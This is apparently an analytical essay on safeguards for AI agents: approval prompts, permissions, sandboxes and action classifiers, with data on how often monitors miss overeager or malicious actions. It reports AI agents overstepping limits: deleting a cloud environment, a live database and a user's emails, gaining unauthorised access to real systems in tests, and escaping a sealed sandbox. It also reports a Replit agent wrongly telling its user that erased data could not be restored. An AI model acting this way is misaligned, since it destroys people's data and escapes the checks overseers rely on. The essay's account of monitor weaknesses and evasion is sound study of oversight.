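| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without human intervention | User error, possible with any tool or by hand |
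| Second incident | AI tools had contributed to another disruption | It did not happen in AWS |

The two sides agree that an outage in December affected one service. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

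Both explanations could easily be true. If the reported sequence is right, the agent chose the deletion and its role permitted it, so either narrower access or an agent that looked for a less drastic repair would have prevented the outage. "User error" describes only the access problem. It is also a slightly odd description of access controls, which organisations usually manage centrally, and here the user's employer also supplied the agent.

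Nobody has publicly reported that anyone approved the deletion at a prompt, so the Kiro incident is not a case of an approver taking the blame. Amazon blamed the way somebody had set up or used the agent's access, and the prompt played a part in that defence. If Kiro normally asks for approval first, its failure to ask looks like the user's doing, so an approval prompt can apparently shift blame even when nobody sees it.

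In March 2026, three weeks after its first correction (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*), Amazon published another, about a series of outages on its shopping site. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. That engineer was much closer to an approver, having accepted a machine's suggestion without knowing that its source was out of date. Amazon again cited user error and said that the cause was unrelated to AI, but it admitted that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

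Neither statement names an employee or mentions any punishment. Amazon blamed the user, but after the December outage it also introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that this review was reportedly not required before then, when the tools had the same permissions as a human operator. Amazon's statement mentions no change to Kiro itself, and the only safeguard it names is approval by another person.

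### Does a recorded click discourage repairs?

Unfair blame would matter even if it had no further effects. Critics of approval prompts also worry that it makes systems less safe, because a supplier that can point to a recorded yes has less reason to fix its design. Suppose that a design change would prevent an expected loss *L* and cost the supplier *c*, and that the supplier bears a share *s* of any loss through damages, refunds and lost customers. A supplier that considers only its own money will make the change if

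*s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a design change to an agent costs its supplier €20,000 and would prevent €100,000 of expected losses. If the supplier bears half the losses, the change saves it €50,000, so it makes the change. If recorded approvals reduce its share to a tenth, the change saves it only €10,000, so it leaves the design as it is. The customer then bears most of the losses but can't rewrite the agent to prevent them.

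The company that uses the agent may likewise blame the engineer and leave the credentials as broad as before. Aviation investigators have long known about this problem. Elish quotes Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" didn't explain why an accident had happened. He wanted categories such as pilot error induced by the aircraft's design.

Some evidence suggests that suppliers think about approval in these terms. In 2015, Tesla considered having drivers sign off on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, much like an approval prompt. Elish cites a newspaper article that presented the idea as an answer to who is responsible when a driverless car crashes. The same year, Elon Musk stressed that drivers using the company's steering software remained responsible. But a car company could also sincerely want drivers to check for traffic,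 and making them look might prevent some crashes as well as shift the blame.

Legal liability counts against the argument, because a recorded human error doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer. Airbus offered the pilots' mistakes as a defence, and the appeal court rejected it. The Therac-25's manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. But liability deters a manufacturer only if the penalty is large enough and likely enough. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the maximum, about seventeen years after 228 people died. Each fine came to less than €1,000 per death, too little to give a manufacturer a financial reason to redesign a cockpit display.

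Reputation is probably a stronger pressure. DW calls the fines symbolic but says the verdict damages both companies' standing. Amazon was worried enough about its reputation to dispute a newspaper report about an outage that it said no customer had asked about. Bad publicity can lead a company to fix the product or to insist that the product was never at fault, and Amazon did some of both.

Uber is the best counterexample to the strong form of the argument. By December 2018, when it resumed testing, it had put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, although both companies had considered the systems incompatible. Later it stopped delaying the brakes in emergencies. Uber made these changes while the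 operator was still the person most likely to face charges, so blaming her didn't prevent the repairs, but they came after a fatal crash whose video had been shown on television.

Most mistakes by coding agents don't lead to lawsuits or press coverage. For example, an agent might delete a folder and the user might lose an afternoon. The incentive argument is most convincing for these small, frequent losses, because the supplier already bears little of them and a recorded approval may reduce its share to nothing. After a disaster, publicity and the courts will often raise the supplier's share again.

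Suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have also started to hand approvals over to AI models. This is hard to explain if they value prompts mainly as legal protection, because each prompt they remove is one less user approval they can point to. But prompts annoy paying customers, so a supplier could drop them for commercial reasons even if it would have liked the protection. If the user chose the mode, accepted the terms or set the permissions, the supplier can still point to that choice, much as Amazon pointed to access controls.

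Nobody seems to have measured whether suppliers fix fewer faults when users have approved the harmful actions. A researcher could compare how quickly a supplier fixes similar faults in modes with and without approval prompts. For now, the incentive argument is a reasonable prediction, with a few cases for it and a few against.

### Who should answer for what

Defenders of approval can reply that somebody has to be answerable. An agent can't pay damages, lose a licence or feel ashamed, and if no person signs off on its actions, an organisation may find it easy to blame the software. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned about this in 1996. In her account, which Elish draws on, blaming the computer is one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the many people who work on any large system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, and companies that own software without accepting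 liability for it.

The reply is right that someone must be answerable, but it doesn't follow that this should be the person at the prompt. Being answerable means having to explain what happened, put it right and perhaps accept a penalty. Causal control means being able to change the outcome. A person can have either one without the other. A chief executive may have to answer for an accident they could not personally have prevented, and in many jobs people accept this as part of a senior position. The operators at Three Mile Island could operate the pumps but had no reliable way to know what the pumps should be doing.

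US aviation rules make the pilot in command both directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how to operate it. That made sense when pilots moved the control surfaces by hand. As Elish points out, computers have since taken over much of the control, but the pilot is still responsible. A company that names an approver for every agent action, perhaps because the law requires human oversight, risks making that person responsible without giving them the authority that once justified the rule.

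One alternative is to hold each party responsible for what it could have changed. The Paris appeal court did roughly this when it held Airbus responsible for the display, the recovery procedure and the safety rating, all of which Airbus controlled, and Air France for its pilots' training. In the database case, the supplier would be responsible for an agent that treats two weeks of inactivity as proof that nobody needs a database. Whoever issued the credentials would be responsible for letting a clean-up job delete live data. The engineer would be responsible for the vague request and for reading the prompts.

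Dividing responsibility takes more work than blaming whoever clicked yes, and people will disagree about the shares. It seems right that approvers keep some of it, since an engineer who didn't expect to be questioned afterward would have even less reason to read the sixtieth prompt. But the engineer should only have to explain what they did with the information they had. If the prompt showed a delete command and a name that looked like a test, "I thought it was a test database" is an honest answer, and the next question should go to the people who designed the prompt.

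## Limiting what an agent can do: design and permissions

Before the engineer saw the prompt about "orders-test-2", other people had given the clean-up agent a deletion tool and credentials that worked on everything in the project, so it could delete a live database. Withholding the tool or limiting the credentials would have stopped the deletion, however little attention the engineer paid. The fourth premise of the case against approval prompts is that earlier controls like these prevent more harm for the same effort. This is often true, but only if people set the controls up correctly and don't change them afterwards.

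### Instructions and enforced rules

A company can tell an agent never to delete a database, or it can issue credentials that don't permit deletion. The model reads the instruction as part of its input and may not follow it. The credentials prevent deletion whatever the model does, because other software checks them when it receives a request. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

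Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, found this out in February 2026 when she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and she says this removed the instruction. The agent started deleting emails. Her screenshot shows that she sent four messages over three minutes, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop, while the commands kept running. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

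The case was widely covered but rests almost entirely on Yue's own account. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, adds that she called it a "rookie mistake". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. Yue had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and the screenshot supports her account of the main events. Her explanation that compaction removed the instruction is less certain, because it is a diagnosis of why the agent acted as it did.

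Yue had asked for last-moment approval and thought it was in place, but the request existed only as a sentence in the agent's context. Software that held every deletion until she answered would have kept working after the compaction. Read-only access to the mailbox would have kept working too, and it is all an agent needs to make suggestions.

Her experience isn't unusual. In 38 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the model had ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context. A better model would presumably ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was no longer in its context.

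### Six limits and what they cost

Each of the limits below is a rule that something other than the model enforces. Each also stops some legitimate work.

| Limit | What enforces it | Harm it prevents | Work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The service that holds the data checks the agent's credentials | Anything outside the access granted | Tasks that turn out to need more access |
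| Short-lived credentials | The same service refuses an expired key | Use of access left over from an old task | Jobs that outlast the key |
| Separate test and production systems | Different accounts with different credentials | Damage to live data during development | Diagnosing faults that appear only in live data |
| Sandbox | Usually the operating system | Changes to files, or connections to sites, outside the boundary | Builds and tests that need something outside it |
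| Spending and rate limits | The payment provider, the cloud provider or a counter in the agent's software | Losses above the cap | Large purchases and bulk jobs |
| Removing a tool | The agent's software has nothing to run | Every harm done through that tool | Every legitimate use of it |

A least-privilege rule that limits the agent's credentials to resources labelled "temporary" would protect the database only if its label were accurate. The company set up "orders-test-2" for a trial, so somebody may well have labelled it temporary at the time and never changed the label, just as nobody changed the name. The cloud provider would then apply the rule correctly and still let the agent delete the database. Credentials that give a clean-up agent no power over databases at all would be safer, because they don't depend on anyone's labels.

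The case for expiring credentials comes mostly from ordinary security. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys, a kind of password for software, and used a substantial amount of credit. The attackers were human outsiders, but an expiry date limits how long anyone, including an agent, can misuse a key, and a spending cap limits how much they can spend with it.

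A case from July 2025 shows why test and production systems need separate credentials. According to UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, the company SaaStr was nine days into building an application on Replit, a coding platform. It had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but the agent ran a destructive command against the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent also wrongly said that the data couldn't be restored. A single credential gave access to both the development and production systems. With separate credentials, the same command would have damaged a test copy or failed.

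Sandboxes protect everything outside them, but they cause a good deal of friction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 41 reports of sandboxes that suited the work badly. Some blocked test suites, builds or access to a graphics processor. Others left the agent free to delete the project's own files or leak a password that someone had shared with the sandbox. When a command fails inside a sandbox, many products offer to run it again outside, and users who see that offer often enough may turn the sandbox off. Of the six coding products the study compares, two have the sandbox on by default, three make it optional and one has none. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that users' most common mistake is to assume the built-in sandbox covers more than it does.

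A spending cap limits how much a bad purchase can cost, but it doesn't distinguish good purchases from bad ones. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, a researcher at OpenAI claims that an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet gave away tokens worth $450,000 to a stranger who begged for money. Even if that figure is wrong, the agent could have lost no more than $100 if its wallet had held only that much.

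Rate limits work in a similar way. If an agent can delete at most *r* items a minute and its user stops it after *t* minutes, the user loses at most *r* × *t* items. At one deletion a minute, Yue would have lost about three more emails between her first message and her last. But at that rate an agent would need almost a week to clear 10,000 emails, and people use agents largely because they are fast.

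Removing a narrow tool is the most reliable way to limit what an agent can do with it. If an agent can only read a calendar, no mistake or attack will make it cancel a meeting. Most coding agents, however, also have a shell, a general-purpose tool that runs any command. Blocking deletion in a shell means blocking "rm", "unlink", "find" with its delete option, Python's own delete function and many others. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent could use shell commands to do something that the rules on its other tools forbade.

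Claude Code's rules illustrate the difference. A rule that denies an entire tool removes it from the tools the model is given. A rule that denies only certain shell commands compares the text of each command with a pattern, so a rule against "git push" stops that command but not "git -C . push", which does the same thing. The documentation warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox where the restriction has to hold. Taking the deletion tool away from the clean-up agent likewise wouldn't protect the database if the agent could still open a shell and use the same credentials, so the company would have to narrow the credentials too.

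### How a request becomes a policy

All of these limits need somebody to decide what the agent may do, and different users want different things. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents. They divide the process into three stages:

- Specification is what the user provides. It may be a sentence in plain English, a choice such as "always", "once" or "never", a structured rule, or even a program.
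- Derivation turns that input into the policy that the system applies internally. If the user wrote an exact rule, there may be nothing to do. Otherwise ordinary code or an AI model translates it, and some systems ask the user for nothing and let a model predict the policy from the task.
- Enforcement checks each action against the policy. Ordinary code can do this, or a model can, or the system can ask the user.

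Each stage can fail while the others work. Suppose the engineer writes, "Don't delete anything we still use." A model translates this into a rule against deleting anything that had a connection in the last fourteen days, and ordinary code enforces the rule correctly. The invoicing database is still deleted because the model's translation was wrong: the database was in use but had no connections in that period.

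Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 systems: little work for the user, a precisely defined policy, and enforcement that always gives the same answer in the same situation. Twelve systems reduce the user's work, eleven define their policies formally, and twelve have predictable enforcement, but none fully achieves all three. The example shows the difficulty, since writing in plain English takes the engineer almost no effort but leaves a model to work out the precise policy. None of the systems has a proof that its enforcement code is correct, either.

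Commercial agents did worse on these measures when Michael and Roesner tested them in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to let a model decide with little explanation. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as drafting an email, even when the user had marked the tool as "Needs approval". The user could prevent this only by withdrawing the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail there without the permission that the ordinary chat would have needed. Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from outside, and the details may be out of date because the products change quickly.

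Only six of the 21 research systems clearly allow a user to change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents were better at this, with some exceptions. For example, Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder from an old session. Reopening that session restored the access.

### A policy for the clean-up

Suppose the engineer writes rules before starting the agent. As in Claude Code, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

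- Deny: delete or change any database.
- Ask: delete a server.
- Allow: list resources, read their activity records, and delete disk images more than 90 days old.
- If no rule matches: refuse.

With this policy, "orders-test-2" survives even if the engineer approves every prompt without looking. But hardly any of it comes from the request, which was only to clean up the cloud project. The request didn't mention databases, set an age for disk images or say whether switching a server off would do. The engineer had to fill in all of this, and other reasonable people would have filled it in differently:

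| Rule for databases | What happens to "orders-test-2" | Where the rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after 14 days without a connection | Deleted | Anything that runs monthly |
| Delete after 35 days without a connection | Kept | Anything that runs once a year |
| Delete only if labelled "temporary" | Depends whether anyone updated the label | Any label that is out of date |
| Never delete | Kept | Idle databases stay on the bill |

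A model that fills the gaps by predicting what the engineer wants has the same information as the agent and may well choose the same fourteen days, leaving the company with a policy that looks like a safeguard but is only a guess. In an example from UT Austin's lecture, nobody fills the gaps beforehand. A program prompts an agent to "fix grades and notify everyone" and gives it production credentials, so the agent works out which grades, students and recipients are meant while it is already making changes.

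Even a complete policy covers only what the agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep these permissions separate from what the user asked for, and keep the boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan. If the engineer had asked only for help with server costs, deleting an old disk image would have been permitted but unwanted. Sending the auditor the raw invoice rows was a more serious case, since the rules allowed both the file and the recipient.

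Exceptions are also hard to make. Suppose the engineer knows that the database "demo-2023" is no longer used and adds a rule allowing its deletion. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so the deny rule for all databases still blocks the deletion. The engineer has to either rewrite that rule to cover every database except "demo-2023", or remove it temporarily and remember to restore it.

### When people get the limits wrong

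People who have just been blocked tend to choose a quick fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Nearly half of Claude Code's active users have a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules probably begin at an approval prompt, where users can choose to say yes and not be asked again. When they choose this for a shell command, Claude Code saves the answer as a lasting permission that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

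In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) allows a reviewer to approve a routine operation once for all later occasions, but recommends that each approval cover a specific command or resource and be easy to revoke. AWS warns that approving every future operation of a given type effectively removes human oversight from that whole class.

The main objection to relying on permissions is that they are human decisions as much as approvals are, and a bad one keeps doing harm until somebody notices. The best-documented recent example comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The same outside company had built all four tests. In each one, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the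 test machines were connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest of the four tests was in January, but neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed old records in July. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

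The prompts made matters worse because they set no limits on which systems the model could attack, and the false statement about internet access gave it a reason to think the real systems it found were part of the exercise. The prompts don't excuse the models' behavior. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and been reckless in pursuing their task.

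Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to do the following, which would have limited the harm in these cases:

- Block internet access by default, and verify the setting before every test.
- Keep API keys outside the sandbox.
- State in the prompt which systems are in scope, and word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
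- Monitor each test as it runs, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. This supports enforced limits, and human approval could hardly have replaced them, since the runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each and Anthropic's first search for such cases had to cover about 141,000 test runs of all kinds. But the incidents also show that when an enforced limit fails, it can fail widely and without any visible sign. A wrong network setting affects every test that uses it, whereas a careless approver lets through one action at a time.

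A second limit helps less if it depends on the same belief as the first, just as the paid testers added little to a classifier because they tended to miss the same commands. In these tests, people who were sure that the environment had no internet access had little reason to write limits into the prompt or watch for outside connections. A second limit helps most when its designer assumes that the first has failed. It's needed even when everyone has done their job. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a properly sealed test environment through a flaw nobody had known about.

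### Deciding once or deciding every time

Even so, a permission has a large advantage over an approval because it is easier to test. Before the clean-up, the engineer could create a disposable database, tell the agent to delete it and see whether the deletion failed. This would take a few minutes, and an equivalent check on the network might have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's case. An approver is harder to test because someone who refuses a dangerous command in the morning may approve the same command later in the day.

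A person writing a permission also has time to think, which puts them in a much better position than someone answering a sixtieth prompt. Claude Code lets a team keep its rules in the same version history as its code, so a colleague can read a proposed change before it takes effect. UT Austin slides advise students to decide what an agent can touch and when it must ask "on purpose, once, instead of clicking through prompts".

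Deciding in advance may not save time at first. In the simulated day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote rules beforehand saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. Including the time spent writing the rules, they finished only about 13 seconds sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving should grow if people use the same rules for months.

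That experiment is also the best evidence on when the one-off decision is worse. The 35 people who wrote rules chose between "allow", "ask" and "never" for four broad kinds of action, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which put the decision off. In hindsight, "never" was the better rule for private information, because every attempt to read private data that day went beyond the task. It would have blocked all of those attempts without hindering the task, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. But they had to choose before they knew what the assistant would try to do, which made "ask" a sensible choice.

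The rules decided 46 of the overreaching actions in advance and blocked 31 of them (67%), while people who judged every action as it came up blocked about 60%. The comparison is rough because people who choose "never" are probably more cautious to begin with. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

When nobody can foresee what a task will require, there may be no good rule for it. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why a program crashes can't list the files it will need, because finding them is the job. A narrow rule will stop the work, and one broad enough to allow it will protect very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes part of the harm in 130 of its 290 reports to fixed policies that didn't suit the task. The paper presents a filesystem that prompts the user when an agent first tries to reach a sensitive location the rules don't cover,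 and can save the answer as a rule. The rule applies to the location, so the agent can't get round it by using a different command. Agents succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. But the user still has to answer the first prompt in the middle of other work, and that approval has all the usual weaknesses.

A permission that was right when someone wrote it can also be wrong a year later. If somebody labelled "orders-test-2" temporary during the trial, the label was correct then but may not be now. An approver at least decides on the day of the deletion and could in principle find out what the database does now. AWS suggests having people reconfirm their riskier standing grants at regular intervals. That would help if they checked what the company now used the database for instead of just clicking yes.

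## Watching the agent while it works: monitoring and interruption

People write permissions before the agent starts, without knowing exactly what the user will ask for or what the agent will have done by its tenth step. A monitor follows the run, so it can take both into account and stop the agent partway. The monitor may be software that checks each action before it runs, or a person who watches the agent and can stop it. Researchers know much more about software monitors, since they can test them on thousands of actions with known right answers.

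### A fast filter and a slower check

Anthropic described the first version of auto mode's action classifier in March 2026. A tool call can go through up to three steps:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. They also pass edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later in the version history.
2. A fast filter judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It is a language model that gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
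3. If the filter flags an action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

Most actions never reach the third step, which keeps the cost down. Anthropic measured false alarms on its own employees' tool calls, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
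| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch anything the filter missed. It can clear a false alarm or mistakenly release a dangerous action. It released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11% of the overeager ones, as calculated from the rates.

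The value of that tradeoff depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, ten of them dangerous. The filter alone would wrongly block about 850 safe calls and miss fewer than one dangerous call. With the second check, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 safe calls and miss one or two dangerous ones. The second check therefore lets through roughly one more dangerous action but avoids about 810 needless blocks.

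Twenty needless blocks in a session return Claude Code to manual approval. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, it would reach that number after about 235 harmless tool calls, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. A stricter classifier would raise more false alarms and so bring back the prompts that people click through.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it represents about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also exclude any overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too. The synthetic cases give a more precise estimate, but only for one kind of harm.

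### Finding consent that isn't there

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were actions that the classifier recognized as dangerous but wrongly treated as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the shared history to tidy it, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

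The request to "clean up old branches", which led an agent to try to delete branches from a shared server, shows where the error comes in. Suppose the fast filter flags the delete command. The second check then has to settle four things:

- What the command would do. It would delete branches on a server that other people use, probably for good.
- Whether a rule forbids this. The default rules block irreversible destruction.
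- Whether an exception applies. None does.
- Whether the user authorised it. The user wanted old branches gone, but didn't say which ones or mention the shared server.

The right answer to the last point is no, because under Anthropic's instructions anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier should block the command, and the agent can then ask which branches the user meant. A classifier that makes the mistake handles the earlier points the same way, but then treats the user's request to "clean up" as consent to whatever the agent has included in the cleanup.

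In an independent test in April, Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about branches, computing jobs, running services and stored files, in which permitted and forbidden targets closely resembled each other. Auto mode let through 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions and missed 81% of unauthorised actions across all four kinds of task. Over a third of all actions were file edits, which the rules pass automatically. Among the actions that the classifier judged, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no check.

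Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with the 17%, because they designed their requests to fall on the boundary of what the user had authorised, and most ordinary work doesn't. Still, a request like "clean up my stale branches" is normal. Another limitation is that a model labelled the actions, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Part of the difficulty may come from what the classifier reads. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. But the classifier never sees the list of branches, so it can't look up who owns them. When Anthropic restored the removed text, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When the classifier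 read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Some automated reviewers can judge consent well when someone has written down what the user permits. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewers on cases where the same action came with different evidence of permission, such as a refund under an active delegation and the same refund after someone had revoked it. Two reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly. Others did very badly, and one designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

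*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) found something similar for rules about what coding agents may do. With definitions of the rules, OpenAI's decision model caught 87.7% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. With examples, it caught 98.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The other models also improved on both measures. So reducing a classifier's false alarms doesn't always increase its misses. Anthropic's second check had that tradeoff because it applied a different instruction to the same information, whereas the examples added information about which actions break the rules.

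### What has changed since March

Several of Anthropic's later changes give the classifier more information or firmer rules. According to Anthropic, the classifier now receives information on whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there, and on whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. It may never approve sending private data outside, even if the user seems to have agreed, so it no longer has to decide whether the user consented to that kind of harm.

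Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested some of these changes with synthetic attacks on auto mode. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These results are decent evidence of a general improvement, but they cover only malicious actions. Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate for honest overreach, which was 17% before the changes.

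According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now blocks the deletion of any resource holding lasting data if the agent didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it. Our engineer asked only for a clean-up of the cloud project and never mentioned "orders-test-2", so the classifier should block the database's deletion even without any information about the invoices. However, it could still treat "clean up" as consent.

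Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that would break them. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose one when the conversation is compacted. This seems to have happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her emails.

### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

OpenAI's reviewer judges only the actions Codex asks to take outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

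It's hard to say which company's check makes fewer mistakes:

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the check judges | Whatever the fixed rules don't settle | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Harmless actions refused | 0.4% of employees' tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

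OpenAI's miss rate is lower, but real overreach may be harder to spot than invented examples. OpenAI's 0.9% figure covers only requests to leave the sandbox, and refusals make up 0.07% of all actions. It is also accurate only if users were right to approve those requests, which is a generous assumption about people answering prompts.

The only direct comparison is a prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with no check at all, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Against an OpenAI model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without the automatic reviewer or the sandbox, and 5.83% succeeded with the reviewer. If anything, the test is better evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work than that Anthropic's do, although OpenAI's model was still less safe. OpenAI has since released a new version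 of its reviewer.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer should supplement sandboxes and monitoring, not replace them. Trębacz and colleagues also say the reviewer can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### A gate that follows the data

A monitor can be ordinary code instead of a language model. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the paper with the invoices and the outside auditor, also tests an automatic gate that uses its record of where each file's data came from. Before a consequential action, the gate compares the action's effect with the user's restrictions. It blocks the action if it finds a violation or if the record is too incomplete to tell.

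The researchers ran two agents, built on small open models, on 120 tasks containing an attack and 120 harmless ones. With the gate off, the software approved every request, like a person who always clicks yes.

| | Unsafe effects, gate off | Unsafe effects, gate on | Harmless tasks finished, gate off | Harmless tasks finished, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
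| Second agent | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

For each agent, the gate prevented about 90% of the unsafe effects, but the agent finished four fewer tasks. The median check took 24 milliseconds.

Most of the benefit came from memory. In a separate test, the full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 16 without a running record of those steps, and 30 without the user's restrictions. A general warning about sensitive actions would therefore have been much less effective.

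These results depend on a monitor that sees everything the agent does. When the researchers hid some of the events, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80. It also blocked more legitimate work because it treated missing evidence as a reason to stop, and only 77% of harmless tasks finished. The 240 runs per agent came from 24 pairs of scripted tasks, so they cover less variety than 240 separate tasks would. Someone also had to state the restriction precisely enough for code to apply it, and users' instructions are rarely clearer than "summary totals only."

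Another design is to run a command first and decide whether to approve it after seeing what it does. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on consequence-aware approval, the test software rolls the command back if the approver blocks it. This should make hidden effects easier to judge, but it can't work for sending an email, which can't be undone.

### People who watch instead of approving

The best figures on human monitoring come from Anthropic's February study. Experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.

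Anthropic may be right that these users have moved to stepping in when needed, but the same numbers could arise without anyone overseeing the agent better. A user with approval prompts can stop an unwanted action by refusing it, while a user who has turned them off has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions would therefore rise as people turned the prompts off, even if they objected to only as many actions as before.

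Longer turns would also raise the rate. Suppose a user interrupts 5% of turns, and then starts giving the agent jobs that take twice as long. If the user is just as likely as before to interrupt in any given minute, the share of turns they interrupt becomes

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

That is slightly more than the entire increase Anthropic found. The longest turns nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but the study doesn't show that experienced users' turns are twice as long.

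Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may just reflect people setting up the product the way they like. People who have used a tool 750 times may also have differed from other users from the start.

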